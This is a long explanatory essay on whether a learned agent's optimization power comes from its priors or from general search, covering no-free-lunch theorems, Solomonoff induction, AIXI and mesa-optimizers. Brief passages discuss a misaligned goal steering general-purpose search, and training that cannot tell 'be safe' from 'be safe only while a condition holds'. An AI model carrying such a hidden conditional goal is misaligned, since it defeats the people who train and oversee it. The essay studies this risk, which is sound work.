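# Where a learned agent's optimization power comes from: priors, search and what follows for AI forecasts

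## What is optimization power, and where could a learned agent get it?

Optimization power measures how far a process pushes events towards a goal. Writers on advanced AI apply the idea to chess programs, language models, people and even natural selection, which produces eyes and wings without planning. On one view, a trained AI system gets its optimization power mainly from being fitted by training to the circumstances it meets. On a rival view, the power comes mostly from a general ability to search for good plans, which would work almost anywhere.

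An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever those actions affect. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed so far. In older AI programs, a person wrote the policy by hand. A learned agent gets its policy from training, an automatic process that makes many small adjustments to the numbers inside a neural network. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates which direction to change each number to improve the network's score on some task, then moves the number slightly that way.

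Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing, and the result is called a base model. *Where do you get your capabilities from*, a 2022 essay, describes this as a shortcut because people have already written down facts, and sums with their correct answers, so a network that learns to continue such text picks up knowledge and some arithmetic. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The system tries something, receives a reward (a number marking how well it did), and training makes the well-rewarded behaviour more likely. For ChatGPT, OpenAI had its model write several texts, asked people to rate them, and trained the model to produce more of the kind they rated highly. Developers now rely on this later training for more and more of their improvements, according to heise online's *AI Safety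 Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment.

### Counting in bits

A driver heading to an airport can turn left or right at each of ten junctions, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible routes. Only one of them gets there before the flight leaves, so a driver who tossed a coin at every junction would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching it. A driver who catches the flight has hit a target that fills 1/1,024 of the possibilities, and the optimization power is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. Each bit represents halving the possibilities once.

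The measure comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, who proposed it in *Optimization* (2008) and worked it out further the next month in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs two ingredients: a ranking of outcomes from worse to better, and a way of weighing how much of the space of possibilities each outcome takes up. Collect every outcome at least as good as the one the agent reached, add up their share of the whole, and take the logarithm of one over that share:

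power(x) = log₂ ( 1 / P(an outcome at least as good as x) )

A driver who picks the fourth-best route scores 8 bits, since four routes in 1,024 are at least that good. Twenty bits corresponds to about one chance in a million. The measure uses a logarithm because real achievements are far less likely than that. In Yudkowsky's example, someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to produce a play by Shakespeare.

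This measure of optimization power depends on P, which Yudkowsky describes as the probability of each outcome in the absence of any optimization. He calls P a "prior measure", but "baseline" is a safer word here because the agent has a prior of its own, which is different from P.

The choice of baseline can change the score a lot, even when the driver does exactly the same thing. If the driver could also go straight on at each junction, and still only one route led to the airport, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible routes and the same drive would score almost 16 bits. Now suppose there are only two options at each junction, but signs lead even a driver who isn't trying to reach the airport to take the correct turn nine times in ten. That driver would reach the airport about 35% of the time, so the drive that scored 10 bits would score only about 1.5.

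A reader's comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of proposed definitions, illustrates this complaint with a taco, which is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. We can fix the measure by making tacos improbable in the desert's baseline. But the commenter argues that to set the baseline, we must already know how hard things are in each place, which is close to what we wanted to measure. The complaint seems right, and later formal work has not resolved it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines an optimizer as a function of three inputs: its power, the values it pursues, and a starting distribution over states of the world, which somebody still has to supply. At zero power, the starting distribution stays unchanged. As power grows, probability concentrates on the states the optimizer values highly.

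The measure is also limited because it uses only the ranking of outcomes. A second-best outcome counts the same whether it is slightly worse than the best or far worse. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include how much better one outcome is than another, but the review finds that one natural fix fails as soon as someone adds a terrible outcome that could never occur. The measure also ignores the resources used. Another commenter, under Yudkowsky's first post, noted that if time and computing are unlimited, the best-scoring method is usually to try everything. Yudkowsky separates optimization power from intelligence, which he suggests measuring by dividing the power by the resources used, or by asking how much earlier optimization it took to make the system that good. He also concedes that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems. The bits are an ideal to reason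 with, and people who say that an agent's prior does "most of the work" have seldom calculated its share.

### Where the bits can come from

Three drivers reach the airport in time. The first has lived in the city for years and makes every turn without thinking. The second is new to the city but has a map and plans the route before setting off. The third has neither experience nor a map, and tries roads, turning back when they go wrong. Measured against a driver who chooses turns by tossing a coin, all three score the same 10 bits, so we can't tell from the score alone where the bits came from.

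The resident relies on a prior, which is what an agent favours before it sees the case at hand. In a trained network, the prior is stored in the numbers that training adjusted. It covers which situations are likely, which solutions tend to work and which actions to lean towards. The prior only stores this information, so the information must have come from somewhere else.

Some of an agent's optimization power can come from work done before it learns anything. Programmers can write a solution into a system, as they did in much early AI, and evolution does something similar for animals. Yudkowsky observes in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008) that beavers build dams and bees build hives, but neither worked out how, and neither could do the other's job. Evolution can also prepare an animal to learn. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters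 and accelerates learning dynamics*, simulated this with small neural networks that had to learn which attributes belong to which plants and animals. The networks that performed best after training had offspring, which inherited their parents' weights from before training, with random changes. After 4,000 generations, new networks started out no better at the task than their ancestors had, but they mastered it in 148 passes through the training data, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved. The journal eLife assessed the evidence as incomplete. The networks also evolved on the same task they later learned, so the experiment shows faster learning on that task and leaves open whether the benefit would extend to others.

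Training data also adds to an agent's stored knowledge. The resident learned these streets by driving them thousands of times. A language model learned from the written record of other people's problem-solving, so people did some of the optimization in its answers long before anyone built the model.

The training algorithm makes a separate contribution. Suppose a learner has been to the airport a hundred times. "Turn left at the petrol station" and "follow the signs with an aeroplane on them" may fit all hundred trips equally well, and give different directions only when the learner starts from a new part of town. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one such rule over another that fits the same data. Neural networks lean towards simple rules even without a penalty for complicated ones, as Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues note in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*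 (2019). A bias towards complicated rules would have produced a worse driver from the same data.

The driver with the map is searching, which means generating candidate plans for the case at hand and choosing among them by some test of quality. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) that efficient search rarely works by checking every candidate, which here would mean all 1,024 routes. Someone planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle first looks for a way to Sacramento or Portland, which breaks a large problem into smaller ones. In the airport example, suppose the map shows that any workable route crosses one particular bridge after the fifth junction. The planner then has to check at most 32 ways to the bridge and 32 ways on from it, for a total of 64 half-routes instead of 1,024 whole ones.

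That reduction in effort could be credited to search or to the prior, because the method of splitting a problem at a bottleneck would work in any city, while the fact about the bridge applies only to this one. Wentworth replies that such shortcuts tend to depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal, so knowing about the bridge helps with every trip across the river, whatever its purpose. There are also general methods for making new shortcuts. One is to ignore most of a problem's constraints, solve the easier version, and use its answer as a guide to the original problem. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives straight-line distance to the exit as a rough guide to which way to go, though Wentworth allows that this is a terrible guide in some environments. A large part of the disagreement between the two views is about how much a searcher must already know about an environment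 before its general methods become useful.

The last driver relies on feedback from the environment, which is more useful the sooner it comes. If every wrong turn leads immediately to a dead end, the driver will know the whole route after at most ten mistakes. If the driver learns only at the end of each drive whether it succeeded, finding the route could take 1,024 drives. Reinforcement learning turns such feedback into a prior for next time. Human ratings are a less direct form of feedback. *Where do you get your capabilities from* points out that a rater who marks down a harmful suggestion has reasoned about what would happen, rather than trying the suggestion and seeing the harm. The information therefore comes from the rater's reasoning and only indirectly from the world.

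Most agents combine these sources. If the driver knows seven of the ten turns by heart, the other three allow only eight routes, few enough to check on a map in a minute. On the coin-tossing baseline, seven of the ten bits then come from the prior and three from search. Without the prior, the driver would have to search blindly through all 1,024 routes.

Optimization is harder to credit when both a system and its designers contributed to the result. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers wrote it once, but the program had to work out each game afresh. Credit for a win could go to the search during the game or to the people who wrote the search, but adding the two together would count the same bits twice. Hubinger and colleagues likewise distinguish optimization during training from optimization by the trained system as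 it runs. A claim that "the prior did it" therefore needs to specify when the optimization is measured. The useful time to measure it is when the agent faces a new case, and the agent's own first inclination is a convenient baseline. The resident's first inclination reaches the airport every time, so further planning adds nothing. Without the map, the driver who knows seven turns and guesses the rest would arrive one time in eight, so the map adds three bits.

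### Three claims about the prior

People who say priors are important can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The weak claim is that no search works without a suitable prior. If the city's streets changed at random after every turn, skill with maps would not help. The no-free-lunch theorems are a related mathematical result about averages over all possible problems. Proponents of general search can readily accept the weak claim, since the required prior might be minimal, perhaps only the expectation that streets stay where they are.

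The middle claim is that most of the optimization power in present agents comes from the prior. This is a claim about amounts, so it could hold for some of these agents and not others. It is like saying that most drivers in a city get around by habit and look at the map only for the last few turns.

The strong claim is that no search ability carries far beyond the domains an agent was trained on. Applied to map-reading, it means that nobody could learn the skill in one city and use it to much effect in a very different one. The middle claim does not imply this. Drivers who rely on habit might still read a map well in an unfamiliar town, and a survey of their daily commutes would not reveal that ability.

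Forecasts of general intelligence depend on which claim is true. If the strong claim is true, an agent can become competent in a new field only through experience of that field, so forecasters should consider what data and feedback will be available in each one. Otherwise, we could use progress in a few fields to predict a good deal about the rest.

An agent made up of separate habits might pick up a misaligned goal, meaning one its designers did not intend, in one domain and behave well in the others. A general-purpose search, as Wentworth defines it, accepts any goal from a wide range and returns a plan, so if it were given a misaligned goal, that goal could direct the agent's behaviour in every domain where the search works.

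Forecasts of how fast capabilities will improve also depend on where optimization power comes from. Wentworth thinks capabilities could improve rapidly across the board once a system acquires general-purpose search, especially if it has already learned many widely useful shortcuts. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, a self-described exploratory essay, predicts considerably slower improvement if general intelligence turns out to be many narrow skills joined together, because improving one skill would then do little for the others.

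## Do the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a general problem solver?

The no-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results about learning and search. Roughly, they show that no method does better than any other, or even better than guessing, when averaged over every possible problem. A forum post, *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant*, criticizes how often people cite them as proof that artificial general intelligence cannot exist, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has used them to argue against the idea of general intelligence. If this argument worked, mathematics alone could settle the strong claim, without any study of how real agents behave in unfamiliar domains.

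### The theorems for learning and for search

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the version for learning. A learner sees some inputs with their correct outputs and must predict the outputs for other inputs. Loosely speaking, if each prediction is scored only as right or wrong, then for any two learning algorithms, each makes fewer errors than the other on equally many possible targets (true rules linking inputs to outputs).

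This holds even when B is absurd. Cross-validation, a standard way of choosing a learning algorithm, holds back part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest, and keeps the one that predicts the held-back part best. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that predicts it worst. Each method beats the other equally often over all possible targets.

The theorem scores a learner only on inputs it has not seen. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) explains that this stops the learner from getting credit for reproducing its training data. The theorem also depends on scoring each prediction as simply right or wrong. If near misses are penalized less than wide ones, as they are when we square each error, Wolpert finds that some algorithms have an advantage without any assumptions about the target. For instance, the largest possible error is smaller for a guess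 in the middle of the range than for a guess at one end.

For search, Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result. Suppose we want to find the lowest point in a landscape that we can't see. There is a finite set of places, X, and each place has a cost from a finite set, Y. A search algorithm looks up one new place at a time and uses the costs it has found so far to decide where to look next. A landscape is any function f from X to Y, so there are |Y|^|X| possible landscapes. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, and any number of lookups m,

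Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

where d is the sequence of costs found and the sum runs over all landscapes. Any measure of success that depends only on d therefore has the same average for both algorithms. The reason is that when all landscapes are equally likely, the costs already found carry no information about the costs elsewhere. Wherever the algorithm looks next, every cost is equally likely to turn up. Someone looking for a peak would do as well on average by walking downhill as by walking uphill. An algorithm that beats random search on some landscapes must do worse than random search on the rest.

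The theorem ignores computing time and covers only "black-box" search, in which the algorithm learns about the landscape through lookups alone. Wolpert and Macready exclude methods such as branch and bound, which use information about how good partial solutions are. The driver who split a route at a bridge used much the same kind of information, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to planning with a map, though it does apply to trying roads at random without one.

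### Counting functions on 19 points

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version of the learning theorem that takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose there are n inputs and k possible outputs, and a learner has seen the correct outputs for m of the inputs. Each of the other n − m inputs could have any of the k outputs, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions agree with what the learner has seen. If we fix the output for one unseen input, the other n − m − 1 unseen inputs remain free, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those functions give that output. This number is the same for every output, so any prediction for that input is correct for exactly 1/k of those functions.

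Their example has 19 inputs and 19 outputs, both numbered from 0 to 18. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11, and must predict where 0 goes. About 288 quintillion functions (19¹⁶) fit the three observations. Of these, 19¹⁵ send 0 to 0, another 19¹⁵ send 0 to 1, and so on up to 18.

Most people would still guess 0, because the function f₁(x) = x fits so neatly. But consider

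f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

where the numbers wrap round, so that 19 counts as 0. The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so f₂ also fits all three observations. At 0 it gives −352, which wraps round to 9.

Statisticians' standard reason for distrusting functions like f₂ is that a large family of functions can fit almost any small set of data, so a good fit is weak evidence that the function will fit further data. There are 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less on these 19 points and only 361 straight lines, which seems to favour f₁. But f₂ also belongs to a family of 361, the functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. That family looks rigged because Ebtekar and colleagues chose its first two terms to suit f₂, but if we set aside our own preference for straight lines, we have no reason to favour either family. A preference for small families is therefore not enough to choose between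 them. Preferring low-degree polynomials isn't a safe rule either, because they fit some easily described functions badly, such as one that equals 0 for inputs up to 9 and equals 10 for all larger inputs.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same obstacle applies to learning from past problems, which they call meta-learning, so it remains even if we prefer straight lines because they have worked before. Suppose, generously, that the learner has seen the whole correct function for each of many earlier problems. We can number every possible function and treat the series of problems as one large function that maps each problem's position in the series to the number of its correct function. The counting proof then applies as before. Even after a thousand problems whose answers were all straight lines, each of the 19¹⁹ possible functions is the answer to the next problem in an equal share of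 the possible series.

Evolution is subject to the same limit. In a toy model by Ebtekar and colleagues, each creature computes one fixed function and survives a day if it returns the number it receives. The creatures receive 4, 8 and 11 on the first three days. If the first generation contained every function in equal numbers, only one in 19 of the survivors would pass a test with a new number on the fourth day, the same as chance. Selection can spread a useful bias that some creatures already have, but only if some functions are more common than others in the starting population. Ebtekar and colleagues think that real evolution began with such an imbalance, because molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, which would have made easily computed functions more common.

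### The actual world is not a random draw

The standard reply is that a problem solver doesn't need to work in every possible world. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes this argument in *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*. He supposes that someone has generated a function by rolling a die once for each input. Seeing some of the rolls doesn't help us predict the others, and Byrnes thinks the theorem amounts to little more than this. Inventing a new technology is nothing like predicting dice. Byrnes describes an AI that produces brilliant papers in every field every few minutes and can summon any number of copies of John von Neumann to help. Everyone would call this AI superintelligent, yet it is consistent with the theorems because it would still be no better than anyone else at predicting dice.

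In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint describe exactly which sets of problems the search theorem covers. When the functions in a set are equally likely, all algorithms have the same average performance over the set if and only if it is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling any function's costs among its inputs always gives another function in the set. A collection of maps of real mountain ranges is not closed under permutation, because shuffling the heights on a map of the Alps gives noise. Igel and Toussaint report that the classes of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed either.

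So the averages in the theorems have little to do with ordinary problems, but this doesn't yet give us a general problem solver. Wolpert and Macready had already granted that real problems have structure. They argued that this alone is no reason to prefer one algorithm to another, because someone has to know what the structure is and build it into the algorithm. They support this with a further theorem, in which the algorithms again perform equally well when we average over all the ways landscapes could be structured, instead of over the landscapes themselves. Even a perfectly orderly world might have structure that misleads a particular learner.

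Rathmanner and Hutter disagree in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), arguing that a learner can assume there is some structure without specifying the type, provided that it follows Occam's razor by preferring the simplest theory that fits the data. Lattimore and Hutter contrast the razor with the theorems in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011).

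The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data. By this measure almost all data are complicated, because there are so few short programs. Fewer than one in 500 strings of bits has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. Assuming "some structure" therefore excludes nearly every possible world, but it might exclude hardly any problem we care about. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum et al., 2023) takes this position, arguing that real-world learning problems share a good deal of structure and that the inductive biases of neural networks match it well.

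Ebtekar and colleagues object that this argument relies on past success, so the meta-learning result applies to it too. They are right if the aim is to justify learning without assuming anything. The objection matters much less for a forecast about AI, because the same doubt applies to expecting the sun to rise tomorrow. Anyone who trusts human science already accepts that the world has the kind of order that some learners can pick up.

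### Solomonoff induction and the price of a poor prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed a formal version of Occam's razor in 1964. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of bits by treating every possible computer program as a candidate explanation. It gives a program of ℓ bits a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. As the sequence unfolds, programs that predicted it well gain weight and the others lose it, and the next prediction is a weighted average over all of them. A predictor that combines many hypotheses in this way is called a Bayesian mixture.

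We can calculate how much a mixture loses by starting with the wrong expectations. Score each prediction by its log loss, which is log₂ of one over the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. Being certain and right costs nothing, and a fifty-fifty guess costs one bit. Let ξ(x) be the probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence x, and let ν(x) be the probability given by the true hypothesis, whose prior weight is w. The mixture is a sum of positive terms and one of them is w·ν(x), so

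ξ(x) ≥ w·ν(x)

and taking logarithms gives

loss of the mixture − loss of the true hypothesis ≤ log₂(1/w)

The limit applies to the total over the whole sequence, however long it gets. If w is 1/1,024, the mixture loses at most 10 bits by not knowing the truth at the outset, the same as it would lose by guessing ten coin tosses. If w is 2^−1,000,000, the limit is a million bits, and the learner might predict its first million observations no better than a coin toss would. If w is zero, there is no limit, and the learner may never learn to predict the sequence well.

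In the 19-point example, a prior that treats all 19¹⁹ functions alike gives each a weight of 1/19¹⁹, so the limit on the loss is 80.7 bits. Guessing all 19 outputs blindly gives exactly the same loss, so a learner with this prior learns nothing. A layered prior could instead give half its weight to the straight lines, a quarter to the polynomials of degree three or less, and a quarter to all functions.

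| True function | Limit under the equal prior | Limit under the layered prior |
|---|---|---|
| A straight line, such as f₁ | 80.7 bits | 9.5 bits |
| A cubic, such as f₂ | 80.7 bits | 19.0 bits |
| A typical function with no pattern | 80.7 bits | 82.7 bits |

With the layered prior, nearly every function takes about two bits more than with blind guessing, but a few take more than 60 bits fewer. Averaged over all functions, the prior does slightly worse than guessing, which is consistent with the no-free-lunch results, but anyone who expects even a modest number of lines and cubics would do better with it. A prior can therefore cover every function while still favouring some, and it loses little by covering them all.

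No computer can run Solomonoff induction, because that would require determining which programs will produce more output and which will run forever without producing any, and no program can do this in general. This matters because every predictor we can run fails to learn some sequence, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short form of the argument. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. A simple program can generate this sequence, yet the predictor never learns it.

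Putnam's argument doesn't average over random functions, so replying that the world isn't random doesn't answer it. It supports the weak claim better than the no-free-lunch theorems do. But it defeats each predictor with a sequence constructed specifically to make that predictor fail. Mountains and proteins don't change in response to our forecasts in this way, although an opponent with a copy of the predictor could.

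### When a bad prior stops an agent from learning

A bad prior is much more dangerous for an agent than for a predictor. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so it gets evidence even when it is wrong, while an agent learns only about the consequences of the actions it chooses.

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as an idealized general agent. It uses a universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable environment, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Like Solomonoff induction, it would need unlimited computation. Laurent Orseau showed in papers from 2010 and 2013 that AIXI does not always end up acting optimally in computable environments, contrary to what researchers had hoped to prove. Jan Leike and Hutter then showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) how badly AIXI can behave under an unlucky choice of universal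 prior. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes three priors that make the agent misbehave.

One example is the dogmatic prior, a universal prior that can be built to make AIXI follow any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, as long as the policy's expected future rewards stay above a small positive threshold. It puts most of its weight on worlds where departing from the policy even once ends all future reward. AIXI therefore never departs from the policy and never learns that doing so is harmless.

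The indifference prior affects an agent that maximizes reward over a fixed number of steps. Under this prior, each program for an environment begins with a string of bits, and wherever the string has a 1, the environment treats the agent's action as the opposite action. All strings have equal weight, so every sequence of actions has the same expected reward. The result no longer holds if rewards from later steps also count and the prior stays the same. The third example, the Gödel prior, stops a time-limited version of AIXI from acting at all.

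A lopsided universal prior is easy to build because a program's length depends on the computer that runs it. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) describes a computer that runs any chosen environment when given the one-bit program "1", and runs other programs only if a long string of zeros comes first. This computer is still universal because it can run everything, but it gives the chosen environment a weight of one half and all the others together as little weight as we like. Hibbard was criticizing a proposal by Shane Legg and Hutter to measure intelligence as average reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. Under Hibbard's computer, an agent's score would depend mostly on its reward in one arbitrary environment. Hibbard also proved a no-free-lunch theorem for agents. Every agent earns the same average reward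 over finite environments that never return to an earlier state, if all environments of the same size have equal weight.

Exploration can help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding a method such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as though it were true. Such an agent would sometimes break the dogmatic rule and discover that nothing bad happened, but it would also sometimes break a rule that was there for good reason.

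Leike and Hutter designed their priors to cause failure, so we can't use them to estimate how often a real agent would have a prior this bad. But they do show that an agent can fail because of its prior even when that prior gives some probability to every computable environment. With one of these priors, AIXI can do nothing forever, despite having unlimited computing power and the best possible search over plans.

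### Simple relative to what?

Hibbard's trick works because simplicity depends on the choice of computer or, equivalently, of language. Ebtekar and colleagues, including Hutter, accept this and try to build a better answer on it. They give the example of specifying the text of *Hamlet*. Someone with no other resources would need the whole play, someone with an internet connection would need only a short command to download it, and someone who knows it by heart would need only its title. Ebtekar and colleagues call everything a learner already has access to its "information vantage point", and they propose a prior that favours whatever is easy to reach from there.

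Formally, they give Solomonoff's universal computer a second input, q, which it can consult freely. We can picture q as a snapshot of the web. A program's length is now measured given q, so a program that downloads a well-tested prediction tool and runs it counts as simple. This makes an unlucky choice of computer matter much less. If we have access to a more suitable one, q contains a description of it, and a short instruction is enough to switch.

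Their main theorem shows that this predictor's log loss exceeds any rival's by at most the amount of information about the data that the rival's code contains and q does not, plus a constant that depends only on the computer. A program containing next year's share prices would easily outperform the predictor, but nobody can write that program today. A second theorem shows that no short program, even one that uses random numbers, can be expected to create such information.

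The authors claim that nothing else we could realistically use would be much better than their predictor. They don't claim that the world is orderly, and they say they cannot be sure the predictor will be accurate. Their claim answers the meta-learning problem because it doesn't depend on past success, but it has limits that matter for AI forecasts. The theory allows unlimited time and memory. The authors even suggest that Plato might have discovered the design of modern language models, given infinite computation to search for good predictors, whereas a forecaster wants to know how soon someone will find such a design. The guarantee also covers only log loss. If predictions are scored simply as right or wrong, Putnam's construction yields a sequence on which the predictor is wrong every time, while either "always 0" or "always 1" would be right at least half the time.

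Their appendix applies the same reasoning to safety training. Suppose developers train a system on safe answers, and some condition holds throughout training but fails once the system is in use. The training data fit "be safe" and "be safe while the condition holds, and dangerous otherwise" equally well, so only the system's inductive bias can favour one over the other.

Sterkenburg disputes the argument that simplicity is objective. Its defenders point out that any universal computer can imitate any other by running a translation program, so two computers can disagree about the complexity of data by at most a constant, the length of the translator. Sterkenburg replies that for any particular piece of data this constant can be as large as we like. Every probability distribution is also a preference for simplicity in some language, one with short names for whatever the distribution makes likely.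 Sterkenburg adds that Solomonoff induction's guarantee of reliability comes from giving every computable hypothesis some weight, and would survive if we assigned the weights on a principle other than simplicity.

Sterkenburg applies this to a study in which Mingard and colleagues randomly set the parameters of neural networks and looked at which functions resulted. Functions that a common compression method could shorten came up far more often than others. Sterkenburg finds this an interesting discovery about the bias of one kind of network, but sees no use in calling that bias an approximation to a universal one. With a suitable choice of computer, any learning method would count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction.

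Sterkenburg has the better argument on objectivity, and Ebtekar and colleagues largely concede the point when they replace simplicity with accessibility. They still think that today's leading AI systems roughly approximate universal induction, based on evidence they call preliminary. Sterkenburg would prefer to ask which kinds of data suit a network's bias. Either way, any learner we can build needs a bias that it didn't get from its data.

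### How broad can one prior be?

That is enough to establish the weak claim that no search works without a suitable prior, however much computing it uses. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, similarly concludes that a system can be general only relative to a specified distribution of tasks. Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can stop a system from counting as general, but this would happen only to a system that had barely qualified. If scores run from 0 to 1 and we replace one task in a hundred, the average score can move by at most 0.01.

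A general problem solver needs a prior, but it may need only one. *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant* asks what would stop us from collecting all our specialized algorithms into one big program, given enough resources. By the log₂(1/w) bound, a mixture of a thousand equally weighted specialist predictors loses at most 10 bits in finding out which specialist suits the problem. The much larger burden is memory and computing, since something has to store and run all thousand. A commenter on the post adds that a chess program's advantage over a general game player comes largely from work done in advance, such as tables of good openings. A general program that knew the rules could do that work for itself and then play just as well.

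The theorems are irrelevant to the middle claim, which is about how much present agents rely on a prior and how much on search. An average over all possible problems contains no information about that.

The strong claim depends on how much different fields have in common. Suppose an agent has learned physics and chemistry and now turns to biology. If its prior gives the regularities of biology a weight of around 2^−10, it will become competent almost at once. If the weight is 2^−1,000,000, it will have to learn biology nearly from scratch, however well it searches. Both cases are consistent with every theorem above, so we need evidence about real agents and fields to know which is closer to the truth.

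## When does training produce an agent that searches, and when one that relies on learned responses?

An agent entering an unfamiliar field can rely on learned responses, search for new ones, or do both. Training determines the balance, usually without anyone choosing it. Theorists have tried to work out which conditions favour search, and researchers have begun to look for it inside trained networks.

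### Solving each problem or learning to predict the solution

Direct optimization means computing a solution afresh for each new case. Amortized optimization means using computation during training to learn a function that can then produce solutions with little further computation. The driver who plans with a map is a direct optimizer, while the resident who has driven the same streets for years is an amortized one. Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, classifies programs that choose each move by exploring a tree of possible continuations as direct optimizers, and almost all other machine learning as amortized.

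Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives the idea a mathematical form, which in slightly different notation is

y*(s) = argmin_y cost(y, s)

Here s is the situation, y is a candidate solution, and y*(s) is the candidate with the lowest cost in that situation. A direct solver usually starts with a guess and improves it step by step. An amortized solver is a learned function that maps s to a good y in one step. We can train it on solved examples by penalizing the distance between its output and the known solution, or without solved examples by penalizing the cost of its output.

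A trained network can save a great deal of time. Amos timed several against a standard solver that started from scratch. One network, which encodes images of handwritten digits, matched the quality of the solver's results about 25,000 times faster. Another, which used 45 measurements to choose 17 joint forces for a simulated human body, was about 1,000 times faster, or about 700 times faster when the task was to plan three steps ahead.

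These figures leave out training, which according to Amos often takes more computation than solving the original problems. Amortization works best on a narrow range of cases, and outside that range the learned function may give poor answers. If answers can be checked quickly, a system can send the bad ones to a standard solver. Many systems combine the two approaches more closely. In AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, a learned network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses these outputs. Conjecture's essay describes people as hybrids too, since we rely on habit in familiar tasks and can plan when a task is new and important enough.

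Direct and amortized optimizers also approach different limits as computing power grows. The essay argues that with unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the best solution, while an amortized one makes the best prediction of what solutions look like that its training data allows. At its limit, a network that learns chess by predicting club players' moves would predict those moves, including the blunders, as accurately as possible. A tree search with the same resources would need only the rules of chess to play perfectly.

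Both limits need qualifying. A direct optimizer finds the best plan according to its own picture of the world, and AIXI with a dogmatic prior shows that this plan can be a bad one. The amortized limit assumes a fixed set of examples, but some systems keep improving theirs. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how this works in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural-network chess engine. The network guides a tree search as the engine plays against itself, and training then adjusts the network to predict which moves the search examined most. As the network improves, the search improves too and provides better examples for further training.

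### A budget for training and search

Training that looks entirely amortized might still produce a network that does some direct optimization. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls such a network a mesa-optimizer and offers a toy model of when training would favour one.

Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, and each needs completely different behaviour. Training supplies P bits of optimization power in total, which should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps. Some of these bits can go into building an inner search that contributes x bits in whatever situation the agent meets. Building it costs f(x) bits. The other P − f(x) bits go into tuning the agent's responses, and since every kind of situation needs its own response, they have to be split N ways. The optimization power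 in each situation is then

(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total as large as possible, with f(x) no greater than P.

Setting the derivative to zero gives f′(x) = N. Tuning one more bit into every response takes N bits. One more bit of search also helps in every situation, but the number of bits it takes, f′(x), doesn't depend on the number of situations. Search is therefore more efficient until the next bit of it takes N bits.

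Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. If we choose f(x) = x² and P = 10,000, the best x is N/2, up to a maximum of 100, at which point search takes up the whole budget.

| Kinds of situation (N) | Bits from search (x) | Bits from tuned responses | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
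| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

When the number of kinds of situation, N, is ten, search is hardly worth having. It overtakes tuned responses at about N = 115 and supplies all the optimization power from N = 200 on. Hubinger and colleagues see the same pattern in evolution. Plants have fixed responses, which must be simple because evolution's optimization is spread over a huge range of circumstances. An animal with a brain can work out what to do in the circumstances it actually meets.

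The change can be sudden. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a search algorithm might be useless until much of it is in place. Suppose any search needs 2,000 bits to set up, for a total of 2,000 + x². The agent then does best with no search up to N = 89, and at N = 90 the best x jumps to 45. Even then, gradient descent might never find the search, because it proceeds by small improvements and the first 2,000 bits bring none.

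### What if every environment needs its own shortcuts?

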